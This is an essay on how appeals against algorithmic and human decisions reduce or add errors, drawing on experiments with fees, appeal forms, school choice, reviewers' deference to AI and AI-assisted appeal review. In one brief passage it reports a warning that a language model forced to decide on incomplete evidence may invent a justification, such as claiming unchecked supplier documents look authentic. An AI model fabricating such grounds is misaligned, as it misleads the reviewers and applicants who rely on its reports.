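With a detection rate of 0.8, reviewers who treat an appeal as evidence of an error leave as many errors as reviewers who ignore that evidence and uphold the original decision whenever they are unsure. Half of the unresolved appeals are justified, so reversing those decisions corrects as many errors as it creates. Treating an appeal as evidence leads to 50 fewer errors against applicants and 50 more against the organisation, and it doubles the number of appeals.

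Making appeals cheaper doesn't reduce the total number of errors either. When an appeal costs 5, unsure reviewers can reverse only one case in 40 before it becomes worthwhile for everyone to appeal. Of the 200 remaining errors, 195 are now wrongful refusals. Wrongly refused people are on average no better off than before. They save 45 on the appeal, but their chance of winning falls from 85 to 80.5 per cent, an average loss of 45.

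The extra appeals could also make reviews worse. Cameron and Kornhauser argue that the quality of a court's decisions depends on its caseload. If twice as many appeals reduced the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.7, 300 errors would remain instead of 200. Daughety and Reinganum find a related danger in a model where an appeal court treats the decision to appeal as a clue to how a higher court would interpret the law. A court with fewer resources may rely more on this clue, which can make the clue less reliable.

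An organisation whose reviewers are far below the threshold therefore has a good reason to tell them to uphold when unsure, if it can get them to follow the instruction. Applicants would then bear all the remaining errors. The choice is different near the threshold, where raising the detection rate from 0.94 to 0.96 would reduce the errors from 60 to none, but only if people knew exactly how good the reviewers were.

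The share of wrongly refused people who appeal matters more than whether reviewers treat an appeal as evidence of an error. If only half appeal, 600 errors remain whether or not reviewers draw that inference. If making appeals easier raised the share from 0.5 to 0.8, 360 errors would remain. Cameron and Kornhauser's model leaves out this benefit because everyone in it who should appeal does.

### Appeals that could not succeed

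The theory assumes that people with hopeless cases know it and don't appeal. School admissions in England provide a test of this assumption. A central procedure assigns children to schools based on their parents' rankings and the schools' priorities, and parents can appeal to an independent panel for free. Panels upheld about one in five of the appeals they heard for secondary schools in 2024/25.

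Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, recreated this process in a laboratory with 1,022 participants. In groups of seven, participants competed for six places at three schools over ten rounds. Each participant earned 15 points for their first choice, 10 for their second, 5 for their third and nothing if they got no place. All participants knew what the others wanted and whom each school had to prioritise. Appeals had no fee, but each required a short typing task.

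Under the strict version of the appeal rule, an appeal succeeded only if the school had admitted someone with lower priority. Some participants played with an assignment method called deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally until they have considered everyone who wants one. This method never passes over a student in favour of someone with lower priority, so no appeal could succeed. These participants still appealed on 1,083 of the 1,845 occasions when they could (59 per cent).

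Others played with immediate acceptance, in which schools give places away permanently in each round. A student who tries for a popular school and fails may find that her second choice has already admitted people with lower priority than hers. Her appeal to that school is then certain to succeed. Participants filed 166 (71 per cent) of the 233 appeals that were sure to improve their result, but they also filed 465 that had no chance of succeeding.

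These results are far from separation. The appeal rule was always correct, so even a tiny cost should have deterred everyone with a hopeless case, but about three quarters of those 631 appeals were hopeless. How badly a participant had done mattered much more than whether she had a valid claim, so an appeal in this experiment was better evidence of disappointment than of an error. Participants left without a place were 44 percentage points more likely to take a given opportunity to appeal than those who got their first choice, while a valid priority claim added only 7 points.

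Suppose people in the numerical case behaved similarly, so that 71 per cent of the wrongly refused and 59 per cent of the rightly refused appealed. Reviewers would receive 6,020 appeals, 710 of them from wrongly refused people. About 12 per cent of appellants would have been wrongly refused, compared with 10 per cent of all refused people. Reviewers would learn almost nothing from the appeal itself, and should uphold the refusal when unsure. The two appeal rates come from different versions of a laboratory game, so this is only an illustration.

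Appeals may be better selected outside the laboratory. Fifteen points were worth 75 pence, and the researchers paid out only two of the ten rounds, so participants lost little by appealing needlessly or by missing a worthwhile appeal. Someone who has to take a day off work to appeal will probably think harder about her chances. But the participants could see all the rules and priorities, so they were better placed than most people to judge their own cases.

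The experiment also supports Schwartz's point that the cases reaching the first stage are not fixed. Under immediate acceptance, 28 per cent of participants ranked the schools honestly without appeals, and 39 per cent did so with strict appeals. A more cautious test that treated each session as one observation did not confirm this increase. With appeals, participants could try for a popular school, knowing that an appeal might still get them into their second choice. About 60 per cent of the improvement in placements came before anyone decided an appeal.

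An organisation can test whether its own appeals are evidence of errors by extending the previous section's audit of 500 refusals to count appeals among the 450 people it rightly refused. The audit found that 10 of the 50 wrongly refused people had appealed. If 45 of the rightly refused people also appealed, only 10 of the 55 appellants had been wrongly refused, and a reviewer who is unsure should uphold the refusal. If only two did, 10 of the 12 appellants had been wrongly refused, and an unsure reviewer should reverse it. This assumes that wrongly upholding a refusal is as bad as wrongly reversing one, and that reviewers are equally likely to be unsure about rightly and wrongly refused appellants. The organisation would also have to repeat the audit, because a rule of reversing when unsure will attract more appeals once people hear about it.

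### A form that took five minutes

Schwartz noted that the state cannot charge people with bad cases more to appeal, because it doesn't know who they are. Requiring everyone who appeals to complete a task can have a similar effect if the task is easier for people with good cases. Atreja, Im and colleagues tested such a task in *AppealMod* (2023) on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators run each community and can ban users from posting. The moderators they interviewed spent a lot of time investigating appeals that users had sent with almost no effort.

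Their system replied to each appeal with a link to a form. Users had to copy out the reason for their ban, answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules, and judge some example comments. Moderators saw the appeal only once the user had finished the form. The questions covered what moderators would have asked anyway, so people with sincere appeals did not waste their effort.

The experiment ran from April to August 2022 in a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. During that time, 880 users appealed, and the system randomly assigned each of them to either the form or the usual process, in which moderators saw every appeal immediately.

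| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Most users gave up when they received the form, although half of those who completed it needed less than five minutes. Completion varied with the user's first message. Only 5 of the 57 users whose first message an automated classifier labelled abusive completed the form, compared with about a third of the others. Atreja and colleagues also trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from a user's first message. When the predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of completing the form were 40 per cent higher.

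Moderators granted 32 per cent of the appeals they saw from the form group and 11 per cent of those from the usual process, so an appeal with a completed form was much better evidence of a case they would accept. This is the most encouraging field result for the idea that a small burden can separate good appeals from bad ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the form didn't keep out anyone with a good case. The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals was not statistically significant, but the experiment was fairly small. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 5.5 percentage points lower with the form to 2.5 points higher. Since the success rate in the usual process was 11 per cent, the form could have prevented the reinstatement of as many as half of the people who would otherwise have won their appeals.

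The form also gave moderators more information, and they said it made appeals easier to answer. They may have become more willing to reinstate users who completed it, which would hide any loss of deserving users who gave up on the form. A granted appeal also does not necessarily mean the ban was a mistake, since moderators often look for signs that a user understands the rules and will follow them in future.

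Atreja and colleagues did not collect demographic information, and they warn that non-native English speakers may have found the form harder. Some users may also have lacked the knowledge the theory assumes they have. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, even though most ban messages gave a reason.

The results also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A chatbot can now answer open questions about someone's behaviour in seconds, whether or not the person is sincere. A form like this probably screens out fewer people today, unless it asks for something a chatbot cannot supply, such as a document.

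### Who a fee keeps out

Atreja and colleagues tested effort rather than fees. In theory, a fee could work better than either of the reviewers' rules in the numerical case. If reviewers always reverse when unsure, an appeal is worth 200 to a rightly refused person, so she won't appeal if the total cost is above 200. A fee of 160 raises the cost from 50 to 210, and wrongly refused people still gain 790 on average. All 1,000 of them appeal and win, nobody else appeals, and no errors remain.

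This calculation treats the fee of 160 as the same burden for everyone. The applicant who lost her job may be sure she will win and still be unable to pay, because she needs the money for rent before the decision arrives. A lender might not help her, since, like the benefits office, it cannot tell whether her case is good. The fee then separates people by their savings as well as by the merits of their cases.

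Without a fee, 200 errors remained. With the fee, one error remains for each wrongly refused person who cannot pay, so the fee reduces the total only if it excludes fewer than 200 of the 1,000 wrongly refused people. If it excludes 400, twice as many errors remain as before, all affecting people who could not pay the fee of 160. The organisation may not notice, because every appeal it receives is justified and succeeds.

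Charging a fee is especially bad when the benefit is for people on low incomes, because those with good cases are by definition short of money. The organisation could waive the fee for poor applicants, but it would refuse this applicant the waiver for the same reason it refused her the benefit, which is that it mistakenly believes she still earns her old salary. Refunding the fee to people who win would reduce what they pay in the end, but they would still have to find the money first.

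One fee also cannot suit different stakes. To separate people with strong cases from those with weak ones, the total cost of appealing must be more than (1 − *q*) × *d* but less than *d*. That range is 200 to 1,000 when 1,000 is at stake, and 30 to 150 when 150 is at stake. A total cost of 210 would stop everyone with the smaller claim from appealing, however strong their case. The organisation could charge a percentage of the stake instead, but the other costs of appealing also vary. If a chatbot reduced them from 50 to 5, the fee for the larger claim would have to rise above 195 to keep out the same people, and anyone without a chatbot would have to pay the higher fee too.

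Other burdens have similar problems, including the delay that Mu suggests as an alternative to a fee. He leaves differences in wealth and patience to future work. Removing the fee is not enough to make access equal. School appeals in England are free, but Cerrone and colleagues cite research showing that they are more common in affluent areas and that disadvantaged and minority pupils are less likely to get into a top-choice school through them.

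An organisation can instead screen appeals by how strong they look. Shavell (2010) analyses discretionary review, in which a court first decides whether a case deserves a full appeal. He concludes that cases with a very low chance of reversal are not worth considering, those with a moderate chance should go through this preliminary step, and those with a high chance should go straight to a full appeal. The benefits office could have someone spend a few minutes on each request and pass on any that include a relevant document. The applicant with a termination letter would get a full review without paying. Someone who was wrongly refused but didn't know which document to send could still be turned away at this step, so the office would have to tell people what to include.

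## Making the human review accurate

The numerical case assumes a detection rate of 0.8, and measured rates are hard to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on US food benefit decisions, also assumes that human reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they look at. In practice, the rate depends on what evidence reviewers have, how long they spend on each case, whether they can reverse the decision, and how much the first decision influences them.

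### Evidence the first system lacked

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals result from outdated or missing records, and 300 from a misreading of documents already in the file. Everyone appeals, and reviewers spot nine in ten of the errors that their evidence could reveal. If they have only the file, they correct 270 errors, so the detection rate is 0.27. If 80 per cent of the people with bad records send a document that proves their case, reviewers correct another 504 and the rate rises to about 0.77. Reading the file more carefully could add at most 30 corrections.

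A reviewer can miss an error even when it is visible in the file. Suppose the benefits office's manual wrongly says that redundancy pay counts as salary. If the programmers built the system from the manual, a reviewer who follows the same manual will refuse the same people again. Reviewers therefore need access to the regulation itself and a way to report errors in the manual.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) examines appeals by sellers whom a large e-commerce platform had penalised. One reviewer screens each appeal, and a second reviewer, who serves as the further review tier, re-examines those that the first rejects. The second reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had made checks that the first reviewer left out, such as validating an invoice or consulting a supplier database, rather than because they reasoned better about the same material.

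In a sample of 27 appeals, the 19 that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.89 investigative actions, compared with 2.00 for the other eight. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.5 actions. The sample's reversal rate was also unusually high, at 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in 136 later cases on the same platform.

The extra work may not have caused the reversals. A reviewer who finds a promising document has a reason to keep looking, and one who overrules a colleague may write a fuller record. Du and colleagues used an AI system to extract reviewers' actions from their written records, so a fuller record could make it look as if the reviewer had done more work.

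One of their cases shows how evidence can build up. The platform penalised a seller after a customer received food that had expired three months earlier, and at first checked only the complaint. Over 107 days, the seller supplied purchase orders and stock records, a third party inspected the warehouse, and reviewers contacted the supplier. The number of recorded facts grew from 2 to 13. The platform reversed the penalty, partly because this was the only defect in about 4,500 transactions.

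*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu 2026, presented at ICML) suggests that human reviewers can also add something when they have no new evidence. The paper uses data from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. An algorithm proposed an interest rate for each borrower, and the platform randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. The paper compares reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical observable credit profiles.

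The verified borrowers received significantly higher interest rates, and the human adjustments helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted. The higher rates could have caused defaults by making loans harder to repay, or the reviewers could have identified risks that the algorithm missed. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate these explanations, and concluded that it was mainly the second. They think reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm, and may also have raised rates as a precaution.

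The information may not have been the same. According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, random selection is only one of four triggers for a check. The others include conflicting information and suspected fraud, which a comparison of credit profiles may not fully account for. LendingClub could also ask for payslips or tax forms. In one set of loans it checked, it found that about 11 per cent of borrowers had materially overstated their income, according to American Banker's *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details*. Some of the reviewers' advantage may therefore have come from new facts.

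This was verification rather than an appeal, because the borrowers had not asked for a review. The reviewers' adjustments also tended to go against them. The study is therefore evidence that humans can find risks an algorithm misses, but it doesn't show that they are good at recognising when an algorithm has been too harsh.

### Time and the power to reverse

Reviewers also need time to read the evidence. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts often ask the county court for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. These requests don't involve an algorithm, but checking them is similar to reviewing an appeal. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages.

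In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, taking 14.1 minutes per case on average. They found that 4 per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, and that in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. Their review differed from the court's in the time spent, and also because they had detailed guidelines and at least three of them examined each case.

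In the numerical case, reviewing 1,000 appeals takes 67 hours at four minutes each and 235 hours at 14.1 minutes each. The difference is about a month's work for one person, which is small compared with the 1,000 at stake for each wrongly refused applicant.

A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to correct it. If reviewers spot 90 per cent of wrongful refusals but need a manager's signature to reverse them, and managers sign two thirds of the time, only 60 per cent of wrongful refusals are corrected. But needing approval does not always stop people from overriding an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a child-protection hotline where workers were less likely to follow an algorithm when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

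A reviewer's authority to overturn refusals is of little use if using it is risky for her. If her manager will blame her for wrongly granting an appeal but will never hear about a refusal she wrongly upheld, her safest choice is to uphold every refusal. The risk is greater if she reports to the manager whose team made the first decision. An organisation can reduce this pressure by placing reviewers in a separate department and using random audits to judge them on both kinds of mistake.

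### Deferring to the first decision

The first decision can influence reviewers who know it, even when they can easily see the right answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect. The work already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

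In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and a teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Teachers were 1.39 points off on average when they thought a colleague had given the grade, and 1.59 when they thought an AI system had. The researchers' regression estimate of the difference is larger, at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. In another version, the fair grade was 2, and whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI system had given the grade made no significant difference.

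The harsh version is the relevant one for appeals, because an unfairly low grade is like a wrongful refusal. But the teachers left about half of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, so seeing an earlier grade may have mattered more than where it came from. They were also grading a hypothetical student and had little incentive to be careful, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

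Other professionals also follow bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in two experiments that physicians trusted an AI system's incorrect classifications of patients and did not use the available information to override them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the system was discriminatory.

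Experts seem to defer less to AI when they do familiar work and form their own view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images before seeing an AI system's advice. They then changed a correct assessment to an incorrect one in 38 of 560 cases (about 7 per cent) and made the opposite change in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found excessive deference to AI and four that did not. Evidence of it was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs.

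The best evidence against strong deference to algorithmic scores comes from real university admissions. Lee and colleagues built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to over 70 per cent of applicants to a selective US university. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

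These officers had a full application to read and no earlier decision to overturn, whereas an appeal reviewer starts with a refusal that stands unless she acts. Her response may also depend on how extreme the score is. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of real discussions that workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An applicant whose score was far below the threshold may therefore find it harder to persuade a reviewer than one who narrowly missed it.

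An organisation can reduce deference by hiding the system's score until the reviewer has recorded her own view, or by showing her only the evidence an AI system has found and not its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the second method with people checking factual claims about which the AI model was relatively unsure. Seeing the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the model's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict as well raised accuracy more when the verdict was right but lowered it when the verdict was wrong.

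A reviewer who cannot see the score still knows that the application was refused, because people appeal only after a refusal. The organisation could mix in some files of applications it had granted, so that reviewers would have to judge each file on its merits.

### When overriding an algorithm does harm

Encouraging reviewers to disagree with an algorithm can make decisions less accurate if the algorithm is usually right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people made better predictions with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. It also cites a study in which only some judges outperformed the algorithm. Overrides can also be unfair. Lee and colleagues cite research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for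 Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Humans do better when they have information the algorithm lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 reports to a US child protection agency. Workers chose which families to investigate, and for some reports they could consult a risk score based on past records. They also had the current allegation, which they discussed in teams. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* finds that loan officers who could depart from an AI system's recommendations increased profits on average, although its data cover only approved loans.

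Defenders of appeals can reply that errors are more common among appealed cases than among decisions in general. Suppose reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time but, unlike those in Cameron and Kornhauser's model, do not know when they are wrong. They will then reverse a fifth of the correct refusals they see. The table shows the effect on the numerical case, which starts with 1,000 errors.

| Cases reviewed | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Wrongful refusals corrected | New wrongful grants | Total errors afterwards |
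|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 1,000 | 9,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Appeals, half of them justified | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| Appeals, as in the school experiment | 710 | 5,310 | 568 | 1,062 | 1,494 |

The same reviewers double the number of errors if they review everything, but remove more than half if they see only appeals and half of those are justified. Reviewers like these reduce the total number of errors only if the share of wrongful refusals among the cases they see is greater than 1 − *q*, which is 20 per cent here. With the appeal rates from the school admissions experiment, the share is 12 per cent, so the reviews would do more harm than good if both kinds of error were equally bad.

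Appeals can also bring in new facts. A reviewer who has a new document, such as a termination letter, should be right more often than a judge who only has a hunch that a prediction is wrong. The research on overrides did not cover appeals, so it does not show how large this advantage is. An organisation could estimate it by comparing its reviewers' accuracy in cases with and without new documents.

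### AI systems in the appeal review

AI tools can help reviewers find relevant evidence faster. Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant, built on the language model GPT-4.1, that recommends whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and links to the supporting passages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the legal requirements, and took 25.9 per cent less time. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted a few that students without it avoided.

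Such gains depend on the task. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether social science research can be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it.

Du and colleagues went further and built a system that reads a seller's rejected appeal and itself recommends reinstating the seller, upholding the rejection or asking for more information. In its first 136 live cases, it agreed with the human second reviewer 132 times, or 97.1 per cent, although the paper's summary gives 96.3 per cent. It never recommended reinstating a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked.

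Agreement with a reviewer doesn't show that a decision was accurate. If the reviewer wrongly kept a seller blocked, the system was counted as correct for making the same mistake. It also bases its recommendations on past reviews, so it can repeat reviewers' bad habits. Worledge and colleagues reduced this risk by having people label the court's cases afresh instead of treating the court's decisions as the right answers.

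The option to ask for more information is useful. Du and colleagues warn that a language model forced to decide on incomplete evidence may invent a justification, such as claiming that a supplier's documents look authentic when nobody has checked them. In their tests, a simple version of the system agreed with the reviewers in 70.8 per cent of cases without this option and 87.5 per cent with it. Part of the increase came from the scoring, which counted a request for information as agreement if the reviewer had relied on checks outside the file.

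An AI reviewer is least useful when it shares the first system's weaknesses. Suppose the benefits office uses the same language model to make the first decision and to review appeals. The model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 400 of them because it misreads a certain kind of payslip. If it catches 80 per cent of the other 600 errors on review but only 10 per cent of the payslip errors, it corrects 520 in total. A test that left out those payslips would give a detection rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate is 52 per cent.

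A different model might read the payslips correctly, but it still wouldn't have evidence missing from the file. For example, the tool proposed in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* could catch a caseworker's typing error, but not a change in circumstances that the file doesn't mention.

Having a human approve the AI reviewer's recommendation is only a partial safeguard. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but put in less effort when a prediction was confident. A confident mistake may therefore get the least scrutiny. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, shows in a theoretical model that even when reviewers are fully rational, a human and an algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two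 alone. This can happen when opening a case is costly and people rely on the algorithm's advice to decide which cases to open.

### Signs of a nominal review

The time spent per case is the easiest sign to check. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too short to read anything. Longer times are harder to interpret, since the law students with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate. An organisation should compare the time with the amount of material in the file. If reviewers spend no longer on appeals with ten pages of new evidence than on those with none, they are probably not reading it.

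Another sign is that reviewers never reverse a decision. Worledge and colleagues found that six of 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had rejected none of them. Staff with a 50 per cent chance of catching each defective request would miss all six less than 2 per cent of the time. Without the re-examination, the lack of rejections could have meant that every request was sound. An organisation can run a similar test by giving reviewers files with known errors and counting how many they catch.

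The written reasons can also show whether anyone considered the appeal. If the applicant sent a termination letter and the reply only repeats that her income is above the limit, the reviewer may never have opened the letter. A reviewer who considered it and still upheld the refusal would explain why it did not change the result, for example because it was about a different job, and would record the checks they made, such as phoning the employer or asking the tax office for a newer record.

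## How the prospect of appeal changes the first decision

The numerical example fixes wrongful refusals at 1,000 a year, however the appeal stage works. In practice, officials and the managers who set up algorithms know that people can appeal, and may decide differently because of it. The possibility of appeal could therefore prevent errors in the first decision or cause new ones.

### Staying just below the point of appeal

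People usually hope that the threat of an appeal will keep decision-makers close to the rules. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an official who sets an amount and would prefer one that differs from the correct amount. Two parties with opposite interests can each appeal at a cost, and an appeal always leads to the correct amount. A party therefore appeals only if the decision is wrong by more than the cost of appealing. Knowing this, the official keeps the error within that cost.

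Suppose the correct benefit is 1,000, the official wants to pay as little as possible, and appealing costs 50. If he pays 900, the claimant can gain 100 by spending 50, so she appeals. If he pays 950, an appeal would gain her only the 50 it costs, so he pays 950. If appealing cost only 10, he would pay 990.

In this model, the threat of appeal improves any decision that would otherwise have been wrong by more than the cost of appealing, even if nobody appeals. Shavell contrasts this with random checks, which also deter bad decisions but only if the organisation carries some of them out. He finds that the state should cover the whole cost of appealing, because the offer costs nothing if nobody uses it. But decisions can still be wrong when nobody appeals, as in the example, where the official underpays every claimant by 50.

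Shavell also relaxes his assumptions. If officials are unsure who will appeal, some people do appeal, and the process may cost more than it is worth. If there are several levels of appeal and the reviewers at each level have their own preferences, the first decision can differ from what the top level wants by as much as the combined cost of appeal at all levels. If only one side can appeal, as when someone contests a US Social Security award, the threat of appeal deters only decisions that are too harsh, so an official could overpay a claimant by 500 without risking an appeal.

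The threat also depends on how likely claimants think they are to win. A claimant who thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of success will appeal only if the official underpays her by more than 100. If she thinks her chance is 5 per cent, she won't appeal even if he refuses the entire 1,000. An official who can tell confident claimants from pessimistic ones has a reason to treat them differently.

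Good evidence shows that decision-makers react to reversals. In *Feedback and Learning*, Bhuller and Sigstad (2025) studied Norwegian courts, which assign cases randomly at both the trial and the appeal stage, and where some appeal panels reverse more often than others. After a panel reversed their sentence, trial judges changed how likely they were to impose a prison sentence. But this reaction does not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

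### Favouring the party who can appeal effectively

The judge in Hübert's (2019) *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* wants the right result, unlike the official in Shavell's model, who starts out wanting the wrong one. She has no preference between the parties but dislikes being reversed. After she rules, the loser decides how much effort to put into finding an error that he can prove. The appeal court reverses the decision if he finds one and otherwise usually upholds it. This effort is a greater burden for one party than for the other.

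Suppose an official at an online marketplace must settle 100 refund disputes between a large retailer and individual customers, with evenly balanced evidence in each. Whichever side she favours, about 50 of her decisions will be wrong. On appeal, the retailer would prove 40 per cent of the errors made against it, while customers would prove only 10 per cent of those made against them.

| The official rules for | Wrong at first | Reversed on appeal | Wrong after appeals |
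|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| The customers | 50 | 20 | 30 |

An official who cares mainly about the final result will rule for the customers, because the retailer will expose more of her mistakes than the customers would. If she dislikes being reversed more than she values a correct result, she will rule for the retailer. She then has 15 fewer reversals but leaves 15 more errors uncorrected, even though she has nothing against the customers.

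The bias affects only doubtful cases. With parties like these, Hübert's formula implies that an official who does not mind reversals rules for a customer whenever the customer is more than 33 per cent likely to be right. The threshold is 50 per cent if a reversal is as bad for her as a correct result is good. It rises to 55 per cent if a reversal is twice as bad, and to 61 per cent if six times as bad.

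In Hübert's model, reviewers uphold decisions where nobody has proved an error despite the bias, as long as it is not too large. A party who offers no proof may have had trouble finding any, but he may also have found evidence against himself and withheld it.

Appeals also change how carefully the official investigates. If nobody could appeal, a thorough investigation of all 100 disputes would prevent 50 errors. If people can appeal and she would otherwise rule for the customers, the retailer would get 20 of those errors corrected on appeal even without her investigation. Investigating then prevents 30 lasting errors and 20 reversals. She therefore has less reason to investigate than before if she hardly minds reversals, and more reason if she minds them a great deal.

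An official who strongly dislikes reversals therefore tends to favour the retailer, the stronger party, while one who hardly minds them tends to investigate less and rely on appeals to catch mistakes. But Hübert finds that bias also reduces effort. By ruling for the retailer in doubtful cases, the first official risks only 5 reversals instead of 20, so she investigates less than she would if she treated both sides equally.

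Other theorists disagree about whether the prospect of appeal makes judges work harder. *Judicial effort and the appeal system* (Feess and Sarel, 2015) describes two earlier models of judges who care more about correct results than about their reputation. One implied that such judges always work less when there is an appeal court, and the other implied that they work more. Feess and Sarel attribute the disagreement to the models' assumptions. In their own model, an appeal court makes judges work harder if their effort improves the accuracy of the appeal decision at least as much as the accuracy of their own. A caseworker therefore has more reason to be thorough if the reviewer will rely on their interview notes than if the reviewer will start afresh. Feess and Sarel designed a laboratory experiment to test their model, but their 2015 draft reports no results from it.

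### Refusing when in doubt

An organisation that doesn't mind reversals could deliberately rely on appeals to correct some of its mistakes. In Cameron and Kornhauser's model, an unsure court should rule against the party who knows the truth, even if it thinks that party is probably in the right. A benefit applicant, for example, knows whether she has lost her job. If the benefits office wrongly refuses her, she can appeal and show that it made a mistake. If it wrongly pays someone who still has a job, he will keep the money and not report the mistake.

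Whether this works depends on how many people appeal. Suppose the office is unsure about 1,000 claims, of which 700 are valid. If it grants them all, it makes 300 errors. If it refuses them all, only the people with valid claims appeal, and reviewers uphold the refusal when they are unsure, the number of errors left is

700 × (1 − *a* × *q*)

This is less than 300 only if *a* × *q* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. If the detection rate is 0.8, more than 71 per cent of people with valid claims would have to appeal.

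Reviewers could instead grant the appeals they are unsure about, since most claims are valid. Everyone who appeals with a valid claim then wins, but the 300 people with invalid claims also have a reason to appeal, and 60 of them succeed. The table shows both versions for a detection rate of 0.8.

| Share of people with valid claims who appeal | Errors if the office grants all | Errors if it refuses all and unsure reviewers uphold | Errors if it refuses all and unsure reviewers reverse |
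|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 140 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 252 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 420 | 410 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 644 | 690 |

Refusing doubtful claims works well when nearly everyone appeals and badly when few people do, regardless of how reviewers treat the unclear cases. In Cameron and Kornhauser's model, everyone who should appeal does, but in the benefits office a smaller share probably would. An operator can easily set an algorithm to refuse every borderline claim, and may do so without knowing what share of people appeal.

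The rule also burdens claimants in ways that a count of errors leaves out. If all 700 people with valid claims appeal, they spend a total of 35,000 and wait for money that the office could have paid immediately. Refusing doubtful claims can leave more errors than granting them, even if everyone with a valid claim appeals. When reviewers uphold unclear refusals and have a detection rate of 0.8, this happens if more than five in six of the doubtful claims are valid.

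Officials who dislike reversals would not follow the rule anyway. If everyone with a valid claim appeals and reviewers uphold the first decision when unsure, refusing all the claims leads to 560 reversals, while granting them leads to none because nobody appeals a grant. Cameron and Kornhauser acknowledge that their result disappears if judges have even a secondary wish to avoid reversal. This is Hübert's main criticism of their model.

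### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis provides unusually clear field evidence of how review changes first decisions. The roles are reversed, however, because a human makes the first decision and a machine reviews it. Officials call each ball in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed, and its result is final.

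*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls in 109 men's singles tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 matches with it. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, and it also recorded balls that nobody challenged. The researchers could therefore count mistakes that no challenge exposed, which is rarely possible for decisions about benefits or loans.

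| Where the ball landed | Type of mistake | Estimated change with review |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 mm of the line, either side | Any wrong call | −1.1 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm outside | Called in | +8.6 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm inside | Called out | −4.1 percentage points |

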